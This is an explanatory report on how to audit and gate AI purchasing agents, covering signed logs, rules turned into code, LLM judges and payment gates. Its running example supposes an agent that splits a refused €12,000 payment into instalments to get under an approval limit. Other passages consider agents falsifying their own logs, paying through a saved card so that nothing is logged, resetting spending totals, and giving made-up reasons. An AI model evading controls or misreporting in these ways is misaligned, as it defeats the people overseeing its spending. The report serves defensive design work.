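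The strongest evidence concerns recording an action as it happens. A program called Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls before they reach the tool. It checks each call's arguments for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It stores the call and the decision in a signed hash chain. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

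Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the difference. The abstract gives 8.3 milliseconds as the time added by checking with tamper-evident records, but the paper's breakdown of that figure lists only reading the call, contacting the checking server, classifying the call and applying the rules, not signing or storing the entry. The full delay may therefore be slightly higher. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, sealing a record took 0.8 milliseconds.

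Aegis meets four of the five conditions but falls short on responsibility, because it records which agent made the call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. The false-positive rate comes from harmless database queries, file reads and similar tasks, so it could be different for real purchases.

The last set of tests deals with missing logs. Suppose several agents write a delivery request together and the ordering system strips out their names. The researchers' method gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words).

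In a harder test, the researchers removed every agent identifier, and attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, against 0% to 4% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure is stricter than that comparison implies. The researchers tested removed names, shuffled boundaries and blacked-out passages, and left deliberate attacks on the pattern for later work. Because the method works on text, it could help find the agent that shortened "fragile, by Friday" to "by Friday", but it can't restore an approval that nobody recorded.

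Nian and colleagues have not yet tested a whole audit, which would mean measuring all five conditions on one deployed agent and reaching a verdict on a known violation. They also looked only at open-source projects, so the logs inside commercial shopping agents could be better or worse.

### Putting the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, either to cover up a mistake or because an attacker has hijacked the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to prevent this. Omega runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company can't read it. The processor also enforces privilege levels inside the machine. Agents run at the lowest level, below the software that records their actions, so an agent can request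 a payment but can't access the memory where Omega logs the request.

Omega logs every tool call, every message to another agent and every decision about whether a rule allowed them. It also attaches a counter that only increases to its stored data, to detect a rollback, in which someone replaces the data with an older copy. The processor can sign a report of which software is running, so a bank could verify that a log came from a genuine copy of Omega. The bank would then have to trust the hardware makers instead of the Lyon firm's IT department. The design does not defend against attackers who have physical access to the machine or who infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

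The prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested lacks the most important part of this design, the privilege levels that separate agents from the log. They estimated that this separation would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent takes to finish a task, but they did not measure it. No test has shown that the separation holds when an agent tries to get around it.

Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, focus on what each log entry must prove. A run begins with a "contract", which resembles a mandate and states whom the agent acts for, what it may do and until when. Each event in the log has 18 fields, including a hash of the contract, a reference to the gate's decision, a hash of any change the event made and a hash of the previous event. A checking program accepts the log only if every action with an effect points to an earlier signed approval that covered that kind of action and fell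 under a contract still in force.

The program also rejects any log in which a refused request leads to an action with an effect. This could catch the split order in Lyon. If the log records the three payments of €4,000 as following from the refused €12,000 request, the program rejects the log. If the agent's software starts a new branch for its revised plan, the same payments could pass, each with its own approval. The result would depend on how the developers defined a branch.

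A log of this kind is useful only if it records every action. Rhodes and Kang solve this by giving a single component the credentials for making changes and letting it act only after the recorder has confirmed the entry. Under this design, the Lyon agent would never hold the bank password. But if an employee had saved a company card in the agent's browser, the agent could pay without producing an entry, and every check on the log would still succeed.

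Rhodes and Kang also prove an upper bound on the probability that a log passes every check while one of the system's guarantees fails. The bound is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes, plus the chances of three practical failures: an action that isn't logged, an undeclared input, and a faulty clock in the recorder. Cryptography makes the first chance negligible. The paper doesn't estimate the other three, which depend on how well the firm manages its systems.

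The checking program rejected every altered log in 10,000 trials of each attack, including replacing, reordering and deleting entries, and it accepted every unaltered log. Working software would always produce this result, because any such change breaks a hash or removes a required approval. The attackers in the trials didn't have stolen keys. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a single computer.

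The two designs could complement each other. Hardware like Omega's could protect the recorder that Rhodes and Kang assume to be safe. The approvals in their design would address a weakness they point out in protected hardware, which can confirm that the right program is running even while that program takes a series of unauthorised actions.

### True records of false statements

A sound log protects a statement only from the moment it is recorded. If the Milan supplier sends a dispatch notice for parts that it has not shipped, the Lyon agent's log will still store, hash and sign the notice. An auditor can later use the log to prove that the notice arrived on 16 March and has not been altered, but not to check whether the parts left Milan.

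Neither team claims that its design solves this. Bodea and colleagues exclude external services from the part of the system that users have to trust. Rhodes and Kang promise that an auditor can replay a run from its recorded inputs and get the same result, but not that those inputs were accurate. They add that if a contract permits a harmful action, the record of that action will still be valid.

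The false statement can also come from the agent. Suppose the log has a field for the reason behind the instalments, and the agent enters "supplier bills in thirds". A language model can produce that sentence without having read the supplier's terms. The entry is still useful because it records the agent's explanation before anyone asks for one, and an auditor can compare it with the supplier's published terms. An auditor should likewise check the dispatch notice against the carrier's own record of collecting the parts, which is better evidence than another signature on the notice unless the carrier and the supplier are colluding.

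### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging of what AI systems do, but this requirement does not yet apply to the systems it covers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require hashes or signatures.

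Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a set of unfinished compliance notes.

For the uses listed in the act's Annex III, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The duties were postponed partly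 because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

Even in 2028, the Lyon agent will probably be exempt. The National Law Review mentions Annex III uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and ordering machine parts is unlike any of these. A bank's agent that decided whether to lend to a person, rather than a company, would fall under credit assessment.

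The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). The report describes practices such as logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use and when, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) by the law firm Debevoise. It also suggests that firms consider restricting agents' access and tracking their actions, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. A log that includes the model version would help an investigator find out whether a strange trade followed a software update.

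The FINRA report creates no new rules, but its themes will guide the regulator's examinations in 2026, according to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. Brokerage firms must already preserve their books and records. Rhodes and Kang cite this duty as a reason to store the whole chain of events behind an agent's action as well as the final output.

French commercial law also requires the Lyon firm to keep accounting documents, including the supplier's invoices, for ten years. But a refused payment moves no money and normally leaves no accounting entry, so the firm may be free to delete the record of the €12,000 attempt, even though that record is the best evidence on R4.

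## Turning rules into tests a machine can run

R1 to R4 are written for people, so someone has to turn each one into a test that takes recorded facts and returns an answer before a gate or an audit program can apply it. R1 becomes a condition on one payment record, R2 a lookup in a list, R3 a classification that depends on facts about the goods and the parties, and R4 a condition on the whole history of an order.

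### Formulas with three outcomes

For a payment p, let a(p) be the amount in euros, and let h(p) mean that a person approved the payment before it left the account. R1 is then:

R1(p) = (a(p) ≤ 5,000) or h(p)

Each half can be true, false or unknown. The whole formula is true ("complies") if either half is true, false ("violates") if both are false, and unknown ("undecidable") otherwise. This is why a log without an approval field is enough to decide whether a payment of €4,000 complies with R1, but not a payment of €12,000.

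R4 needs a running total. For an order o, let T(o) be the sum of all earlier payments plus the one that the agent now requests:

T(o) = Σ a(p), over every payment p for order o

Three more facts matter:

- A(o): a person approved the order's total in advance.
- B(o): the supplier's own terms require these instalments.
- F(o): a gate has already refused a larger payment for the same order.

One way to write R4, starting with the second payment on an order, is:

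| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Complies | T(o) ≤ 5,000, or A(o), or B(o) without F(o) |
| Violates | T(o) > 5,000 and F(o), with neither A(o) nor B(o) |
| Undecidable | Everything else, including cases where the log lacks a fact that would settle the matter |

When the Lyon agent requests its second instalment on 16 March, T(o) reaches €8,000. Suppose the gate had refused €12,000 before the first instalment and nobody approved the total. If the Milan supplier's terms require full payment on order, the second instalment violates R4. The gate can stop it, but the agent has already paid the first €4,000. If the log doesn't contain the supplier's terms, the result is undecidable. A gate that receives the order itself can use the order's total in place of T(o) and flag the problem on 2 March.

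The formula only approximates R4, because no field records the agent's motive. If the manager had agreed to the three instalments by phone, the formula would flag a violation that never happened.

For R2, the gate looks up the supplier in the sanctions list in force that day. The result is undecidable if the supplier's name matches an entry but the gate can't determine whether both refer to the same company.

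Testing R3 requires more facts. The Milan invoice should normally carry no Italian VAT if both firms are registered for VAT in different EU countries, the buyer has given the seller a valid VAT number, and the parts travel from Italy to another EU country. If a Lyon employee collects the parts and fits them to a machine in Turin, the parts never leave Italy, and Italian VAT is normally due. A gate can check the VAT numbers before the first instalment, but it may have no evidence of where the parts went until after delivery, so R3 may stay undecidable until the audit.

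Even so, R3 is one of the easier legal rules to encode. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a study of Dutch insolvency law, notes that tax law suits encoding because it consists largely of calculation and has fewer open-textured terms. These are terms that take judgment to apply, such as "misleading" in a ban on misleading a customer.

### What a gate can enforce

Some rules can be written as a clear formula, yet no gate can enforce them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor, which sees only the steps so far, can enforce a rule only if every breach occurs at a definite point and nothing later can correct it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

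R1 meets this condition because the breach occurs when an unapproved payment above €5,000 leaves the account. A ban on paying sanctioned suppliers also meets it. A rule that the supplier must eventually deliver what the firm has paid for doesn't, because the parts could always arrive later. In a similar example from electronic commerce, Schneider explains that a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serve that customer, but can't guarantee the service, because the seller can do nothing.

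Adding a deadline helps an auditor more than it helps a gate. If the parts are due within 30 days, an auditor can detect the breach on day 31, but a gate can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. In one of its examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins. In another, a delivery must follow a request within three time units, and the monitor can only detect that the deadline has passed.

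The Lyon firm can avoid part of the problem by changing the rule so that the gate releases the third instalment only after a carrier confirms delivery. The supplier may still fail to deliver, but the firm would then lose no more than €8,000.

R4 causes a different difficulty because it refers to motive. Schneider shows that a monitor can't enforce a rule if a breach depends on what the program would have done in other possible runs. The standard example is a ban on leaking a secret, which a program breaches if its output would have been different had the secret been different. Similarly, whether the Lyon agent split the order to avoid R1 depends on what it would have done with a limit of €50,000. An auditor could rerun the agent several times with that limit to see whether it still chose three instalments. The results would be evidence of the agent's habits, but they couldn't settle why it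 acted as it did in March.

The firm could adopt a stricter rule that would be easier to enforce, requiring approval for every order totalling more than €5,000, however the agent pays. A gate that enforces this rule would also prevent every breach of R4, but it would delay legitimate instalment plans. Schneider warns of this side effect in general terms and gives the extreme case of a monitor that prevents every breach by permitting nothing.

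Two points from the same paper apply to Lyon. Several monitors side by side enforce all their rules together, so the bank can run R2 while the firm runs R1 and R4. And a formula covers only the actions its author thought of. If "payment" in R4 means only a bank transfer, the running total will leave out a purchase on the company card.

### One history or every possible path

A firm might prefer to prove in advance that its purchasing process can never break a rule, instead of checking individual orders. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen (2015), in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, compared the difficulty of the two. They modelled a business process as a diagram of tasks, some of which exclude each other and some of which can happen in any order. Each obligation has a condition that triggers it, a deadline, and a condition that fulfils it. In one of their examples, ordering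 at a restaurant triggers the obligation to pay the bill, and leaving is the deadline.

Checking one finished history takes little computation. A program goes through the history once and keeps a list of the obligations in force at each step. Its running time grows at most in proportion to n × o × T, where n is the number of tasks, o the number of obligations and T the time to test one condition. Ten tasks and four obligations need on the order of 40 such tests.

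Checking every path is much harder. Ten tasks that can happen in any order allow 3,628,800 different paths. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that deciding whether at least one path complies is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the input grows. They showed that a fast method would also solve the famously hard problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether all paths comply is coNP-complete, which is hard in the same way. Both results hold for processes without loops. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) adds that checking all paths stays coNP-complete even with a single obligation that is always in force, provided that the obligation can be written as a logical formula.

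These are worst cases. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues note in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real process models are usually small enough for a computer to try every path, except where computing power is scarce, as on a blockchain. An AI agent poses a more basic problem because it plans its own steps, so nobody has a diagram of the paths it might take. For the Lyon order, the realistic options are to test the history at the gate as it grows or in an audit once it is complete.

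### Law written as code

Programmers have been turning law into software since at least 1986, when a team encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language for logical rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists government efforts such as New Zealand's Better Rules programme and Denmark's requirement that new legislation be digital-ready, both of which date from 2018. France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language for statutes. Catala programmers usually work beside a lawyer and annotate the law line by line. In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code and used the code to build a compliance tool.

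Careful encodings can be very accurate where the law is mostly arithmetic. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites Mlang, a compiler for the French income tax code. Mlang passed all 476 usable 2018 cases in a private test set that lawyers wrote for the tax administration.

Language models can write much of the code, but their output needs checking. In *Law And Order* (2026), Han, Takashima and Wei had models turn US tax forms and instructions into programs. The best model on its own reached 66% accuracy. The researchers then compared each cell of the computed forms with tax returns that people had prepared, and had the system repair the faulty parts. After these repairs, the system got every cell right on 51 returns it had not seen before. The repair step needs correct answers to compare against, and few areas of law have a comparable stock of worked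 examples.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax provisions 88.8% of the time. Valid syntax means only that a computer accepts the program, which can still misstate the law.

Bae tested legal accuracy more directly, by comparing hand-written code for a rule with 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they counted as small or medium enterprises. Most evaluations compare a program with answers from someone who read the same law, so a shared misreading goes unnoticed. The code agreed with 83–86% of the disclosures. Adding one transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until 31 March 2018, raised agreement to 89–90%. That provision is in an addendum, not in the main text of the law, where a programmer would look first. The remaining disagreements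 could reflect errors in the code or in the companies' statements.

Two competent people can also encode the same text differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that three experienced coders independently encoded provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They chose identical terms at most 10% of the time and never wrote an identical rule. When matches in meaning also counted, agreement rose to about 50% for terms but only 3% for rules. A supplier in Milan and a buyer in Lyon who each encoded the VAT rules could end up with programs that give different results for the same invoice.

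### Compiling a company policy into checks

A firm's own policy is shorter than a tax code, and the firm can say what it meant. Several research groups have built tools that translate written policies into checks on an agent's actions. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe one from the company Corners. It works in four passes:

1. Fixed code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It may use only conditions from a vocabulary that people have prepared. The model does this five times, and only rules that win a majority survive.
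3. Fixed code tests each candidate for defects, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Fixed code writes out the final rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The resulting gate makes its decisions without a language model. It takes facts only from tool call results and what the user says, so an agent can't satisfy R1 by claiming that the manager agreed.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. With the gate, the share of the agent's record-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also took fewer such actions, 116 instead of 353, but its success at completing tasks did not fall. These rates cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring, and they depend on how one reads them. Under a more lenient reading of when the agent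 must ask the customer for confirmation, the airline agent's rate without the gate was 36.8%.

The third pass was essential because it found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the authentication tools. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

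A rule can pass these tests and still have the wrong meaning. During development, a telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. The researchers found the error when they replayed old conversations through the gate and the rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests. The Lyon firm could replay last year's purchases in the same way before it lets a new gate block anything.

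The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish preconditions, which block an action until a condition holds, from prohibitions, which block it while a condition holds. If R1 requires a recorded approval for payments above €5,000, the gate blocks any such payment that has no approval record. If R1 instead forbids payments that the manager has marked as rejected, the same payment goes through. The gate has to allow or block every payment, so the firm must choose which it does when a rule is undecidable.

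Other tools have similar weaknesses. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's translation exactly matched the reference for about 44% of 714 policy sentences. The enforcement software couldn't check conditions, so in one version it granted conditional permissions at all times, which made 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) broader than the policy. An equivalent error in Lyon would turn "may pay more than €5,000 with approval" into "may pay more than €5,000". Yu and colleagues also cite AgentSpec, a system in which a model wrote rules for robots and other embodied agents. It had a precision (the share of flagged items that break a rule) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of rule-breaking items that are flagged) of 70.96%, so it missed more than a quarter of the rule-breaking items.

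Formal proof can remove some of these errors. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a small checking function for each rule, such as one that tests where a refund goes before the agent cancels an order. The model can also write a formal specification and prove, in the proof language Lean, that the function matches it. But because the model also writes the specification, the proof can't show that the specification matches the written policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which translates policies into the logic language Datalog, notes the same problem with its own translations. It calls for a check that every requirement has at least one formal rule. If that check fails, the translation may be wrong, or the original policy may be ambiguous, which is useful for the firm to know.

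### Language models as judges

Some rules can't be turned into code because no recorded field shows whether they were followed. A language model can instead compare a policy written in plain language with the record of what the agent did. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested an after-the-fact audit of this kind in *Write Once, Check Many*. One model reads an agent's history and writes a short factual account, called a ledger, without knowing which policies will apply. Later, a second model reads the ledger and a policy, and gives the history a suspicion score from 1 to 10. An organisation could use this to check old transactions against a new rule, and repeated checks would involve reading far less text because the model reads the ledgers instead of the full histories.

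The study used 900 histories from three sets of agent tests. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a history breaking the policy scores higher than one that complies, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The most interesting results for R4 concern policies that combine several facts, such as an action and the user's original request. On 300 histories, a model with 12 billion parameters reached .777 when it used ledgers. A model with 31 billion parameters that reread the full histories reached .713. The average hides large differences between policies:

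| Policy | 12B model, ledger | 12B model, full history | 31B model, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combined-fact policies | .777 | .706 | .713 |
| No email to a recipient the user did not mention | .840 | .591 | .630 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | .965 | .924 | .986 |

Most of the ledger's advantage comes from the email policy. On the spending limit, which is closest to R4, all three did well and the larger model did best. In a different set of histories from airline and retail customer service, the larger model led by .080 on policies that required counting orders and adding amounts.

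Ranking histories well is easier than deciding which ones to flag. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of compliant histories, the ledger method caught 60% of the violations of the combined-fact policies. The 31B model caught 45%, and the 12B model with full histories caught 6%. Nagarajan and colleagues say that a clean result doesn't prove that an agent complied, and they recommend keeping the full histories.

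Some ledgers left out facts needed to check a policy. One ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to one line and dropped the amount. Ledgers in ordinary prose did better, but when an action had a recipient, amount or file, they recorded that detail with it only 71% of the time. Ledgers also failed when a user and an agent could both act and the ledger did not record who had done what.

Their accuracy fell furthest behind on the contents of messages. On two policies that required judgment, including a ban on passing on private information, the ledger method scored .127 below the same model with the full history. This suggests the method may also do poorly on a rule against misleading the Milan supplier, where the exact words of an offer matter. The models in the study were small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better, but no model that relies on the ledger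 can use a fact the ledger omits.

Ordinary code works better for some of this work. In the airline and retail histories, a script that listed each action with its amounts and identifiers outperformed the ledgers on policies about a single action, with an AUC of .963 against .938. The script had an advantage because it could use details of some actions that the other methods did not receive. On the combined-fact policies it scored .496, no better than guessing, because it left out the user's messages.

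For R4, it makes sense for code to add up the payments and for a model to find the instalment terms in the supplier's documents. *Machina Pauliana* divides the work the same way for a Dutch rule that lets creditors undo certain transactions by a debtor. People wrote the rule in Catala, and a language model only supplies the inputs that need interpretation, with explanations that draw on past cases. A reviewer can then dispute one input without questioning the whole decision.

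### Judgment, change and escalation

Critics of rules as code object that law requires judgment and keeps changing. Bae's study supports both objections. German health insurers may bar a hospital from certain operations if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will perform enough of them. Among hospital sites below the required number, the share that kept the right to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64% over the years studied. Bae concludes that nobody can encode this judgment. In US income tax, where the rules are far more mechanical, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

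A simple rule like R1 can also be misapplied when it changes. Suppose the Lyon firm lowers its limit to €2,000 on 20 March but lets orders already under way keep the old limit. A gate that has only the new limit would stop the third instalment on 30 March. The firm needs to store each version of the rule with its dates, along with the exception, which Bae's results suggest people are likely to leave out.

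Programmers also lack the authority to answer some questions. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* points out that in some legal systems only courts can give an authentic interpretation, and they do so only for disputed provisions. Until a court rules, an encoded rule is one reading of the law. Bae's version of the Korean rule included a contested reading, and the companies' disclosures matched it in 130 of the 189 cases where it made a difference. This is useful evidence of practice, but it wouldn't bind a judge.

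Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that compliance checking will be automated because AI systems change too fast for people to check by hand. They write about laws that regulate AI systems, but the point about speed also applies to agents that buy things. Their proposed checker needs inputs that are complete, current and verifiable, and it should above all avoid declaring something compliant when it isn't. Meeting these conditions would be hard, and it still wouldn't settle which reading of a vague law is correct.

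A more modest reply to the objection is that many duties are structural, and a machine can refer the others to a person. *ARCHER* (2026), a system that checks building designs against codes of practice, returns one of five results. A parking space passes if it is at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long, and fails if it is smaller. The system marks a space as not applicable if the rule doesn't cover its floor, and raises an alert if the design file contains invalid data. It flags a space for a manual check if either dimension is 10 metres or more, because someone has probably mislabelled it.

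The last two results split "undecidable" into two cases, a distinction that would be useful for the Lyon order. An invoice without a VAT number is bad data, and the agent can ask the supplier for a corrected one. Three instalments with no stated reason have to go to a person who can telephone Milan. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) suggest a similar fallback for privacy policies. Several language models translate each policy into a formal model, and a person reviews the result where the language models disagree. Their system could not translate one clause, which said only that a company considers "a number of factors" when deciding how long to keep data.

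Escalation works only if the system can detect when it can't judge a case reliably. A missing VAT number is easy to detect, and so is disagreement between models. A misleading message to the supplier may produce neither signal, since every field in the order can be complete and correct. For rules like the one against misleading suppliers, the firm would have to select some orders for human review even when there is no alert, and keep the agent's messages for the reviewer to read.

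## Checking a payment before it goes through

A mandate, a log and machine-testable rules are the parts of a gate. Take the second instalment to Milan on 16 March, and suppose that the purchasing manager has signed a mandate with a budget of €12,000. A gate run by the Lyon firm could handle the payment as follows:

1. The agent sends the gate a request with the order number, the invoice, the supplier's account and the amount, €4,000.
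2. The gate verifies the mandate and confirms that it covers this agent and this supplier.
3. The gate tests the rules. R1 holds because €4,000 is under the limit, R2 because the supplier is not on that day's sanctions list, and R4 because the manager approved the total. R3 stays undecidable until the parts arrive in Lyon.
4. The gate decides. The firm chose in advance to let payments through when only R3 is open, so the gate approves this one. It sets €4,000 of the budget aside, which leaves €4,000 for the third instalment.
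5. The gate signs an attestation, which is a statement of which checks it ran and what they returned. The attestation includes the version of each rule and list, and a hash of the payment instruction.
6. The gate sends that exact instruction to the bank, which runs its own checks and settles the payment. Once the bank confirms, the gate records the €4,000 as spent.

### Keeping the agent behind the gate

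The Lyon agent could skip all six steps if it had another way to pay, so Rhodes and Kang gave the credentials to a single component that the agent can't control. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to cryptocurrency wallets. The agent can request a signature on a payment, but the design depends on the assumption that only the gate can use the signing key. If an agent, or an attacker who has hijacked it, can call the signing function directly, the eight checks that AESP runs on each payment offer no protection.

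Holding the key isn't enough, because an agent could describe a payment as €400 to Milan and attach an instruction that sends €4,000 to a stranger. AESP's gate therefore reads the amount and the payee from the instruction it is about to sign. If it can't read them, it passes the payment to a person. The agent also must not have access to the files that hold the policies and running totals, since it could reset a total to zero and spend the budget again. A new policy takes effect only once the principal signs it.

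A gate can also sit in the wallet, at the bank or on the ledger that carries the payment. Davidovic and Tourpe mention wallet standards that enforce spending limits and restrict who can receive money. A gate at the bank is harder for the agent to avoid than one in the firm's purchasing software, but the bank usually doesn't have the order or the invoice.

### Pre-trade controls in securities markets

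For more than a decade, stockbrokers in the United States that can send orders directly to an exchange have had to check those orders first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, adopted this requirement as Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker's controls must stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders for securities that the customer may not trade. The rule covers orders from both people and computers.

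The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with narrow exceptions, so a customer can't raise its own credit limit. Wang makes a similar assumption, but here it is a legal requirement. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, so the rule doesn't rely only on checks made before a trade.

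The first enforcement case concerned Knight Capital, a brokerage firm whose faulty software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had risk controls, but the SEC (2013) found that it had not linked the account receiving the trades to the controls on its overall exposure. It also had no adequate control at the last point before orders went out, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails had pointed to an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

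The missing comparison would be easy to build for the Lyon order. If the order has three instalments, the gate can stop a fourth payment even when the amount is small and the supplier is genuine.

A law requiring checks before a trade doesn't guarantee that the checks are good. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists faults that the regulator still finds at brokers, including limits too loose for the firm's business, whole types of order left out of the checks, and separate control systems that don't combine a customer's activity. The rule applies only to brokers with market access, so it doesn't cover a manufacturer's purchasing agent.

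### Eight checks and the most permissive policy

AESP's checks run in a fixed order. A policy for the Lyon agent might look like this:

| Check | What it tests | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount of this payment | At most €5,000 |
| 2 | Time of day | 08:00 to 18:00 |
| 3 | Payee's address | On the approved list |
| 4 | Blockchain | On the approved list |
| 5 | Type of operation | Transfers only |
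| 6 | First payment under this policy | A person must review it |
| 7 | Balance left afterwards | At least €10,000 |
| 8 | Daily, weekly and monthly totals | At most €12,000 a month |

A payment has to pass all eight checks of one policy. If it fails any of them, the gate tries the agent's next policy, and it approves the payment as soon as one policy allows it. Suppose the firm also has a policy for urgent repairs that allows payments of up to €20,000 to any supplier. A €12,000 payment to Milan fails check 1 of the table but passes under the repairs policy, even though nothing needs repair. By contrast, when several of the monitors that Schneider described run side by side, one refusal is enough to stop the program.

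Wang chose this design deliberately. Each policy grants a permission, and the principal is responsible for keeping it narrow. Raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or face scan on the principal's phone. That protects against an agent that tries to raise its own limit, but not against a policy that is too broad, such as the repairs policy a manager wrote in a hurry two years ago. To make R1 hold for every payment, the firm would need a rule that no policy can override.

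The limits also apply to each digital currency separately. If the firm allows €12,000 a month in each of two euro stablecoins, the agent can spend €24,000 a month in total.

Wang has published a plan for testing AESP but no results yet. The target is for the gate to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. The plan is unclear about what would count towards the 90%, because the published procedure can only approve a payment or escalate it to a person, and Wang says that escalated payments don't count as blocked.

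### A stablecoin payment that can be pending

A gate with a third outcome can wait for missing evidence. In *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, See and Tan (2026) built one for payments that an agent authorises with an x402-style signature. See works at Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and Tan at the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, but the paper gives their own views, not their employers'.

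In one system, the buyer's agent signs a payment authorisation, and a separate compliance agent submits it to a policy wrapper, a program on the blockchain that holds back the transfer until checks have run. The checks return PASS, FAIL or PENDING, and the blockchain stores the result as an attestation linked to the transaction.

See and Tan demonstrated two scenarios. In the first, the payment passed the sanctions check and the source-of-funds check, and settled at once. In the second, the amount exceeded the threshold above which the buyer must document where the money came from, so the wrapper returned PENDING and moved no money. The compliance agent then proposed splitting the payment in two. One part met the existing conditions and settled, while the rest went into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until a condition is met. The buyer submitted the missing evidence, and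 the compliance agent released the rest.

With a threshold of €5,000, a €12,000 payment to Milan could become €5,000 now and €7,000 in escrow. This resembles the split that R4 forbids, but the wrapper has a record of the full €12,000, and the supplier can't get the second part until the evidence arrives. A gate that treated the two parts as unrelated payments would lose this protection. The demonstration doesn't address whether a regulator would accept the release of the first part before seeing any evidence.

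This was a demonstration, not a field trial. The paper reports no error rates or processing times, neither scenario ended in FAIL, and nobody attacked the system. The demonstration shows that software can connect these steps, but not how often they would work with real customers and disputed evidence.

The wrapper comes from Global Layer One, a project whose participants include central banks and large commercial banks. Ledger Insights' *Global Layer One launches tokenized asset toolkits* explains that the wrapper is separate from the stablecoin, so the same coin can follow different rules in different countries. The software that evaluates the rules will most likely run outside the blockchain because that is cheaper. The attestation would then permanently record a result from someone else's computer, and an auditor would still have to trust that computer.

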